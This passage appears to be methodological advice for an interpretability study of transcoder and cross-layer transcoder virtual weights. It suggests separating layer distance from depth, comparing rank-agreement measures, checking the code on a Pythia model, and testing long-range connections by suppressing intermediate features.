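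Distance is also hard to separate from depth. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its transcoders cover 17 layers. These form 16 pairs at distance one but only one pair at distance 16, which joins the earliest features to the latest. A single curve would therefore mix the effect of distance with differences between early, middle and late features. Plotting separate curves for each target layer, and again for each source layer, would help distinguish these effects.

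For the cross-layer transcoder, it would help to record each decoder's contribution separately and plot the results against distance from where the source writes, as well as from where it reads. If the results depend mainly on the number of attention sublayers crossed, the curves for the two types of transcoder should be more alike when plotted by distance from where the source writes.

The researcher should report net and absolute direct shares for every bin, along with rank agreement for raw weights, ERA and TWERA. Computing agreement with both residual-direct contributions and whole edges would help explain any drop with distance. If agreement dropped only for whole edges, attention would be the likely cause. If it dropped equally for both, the likely cause would be variation in the sources' activations. Running the code on a Pythia model would help check it, because the model's attention-direct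 contributions at distance one should be exactly zero.

Strong long-range connections in the cross-layer transcoder need a further test on the original model. A researcher could use a per-layer transcoder to find intermediate features, suppress them, and measure whether the late feature weakens. If it does, the long-range virtual weight probably represents, at least partly, a chain through those intermediate features.
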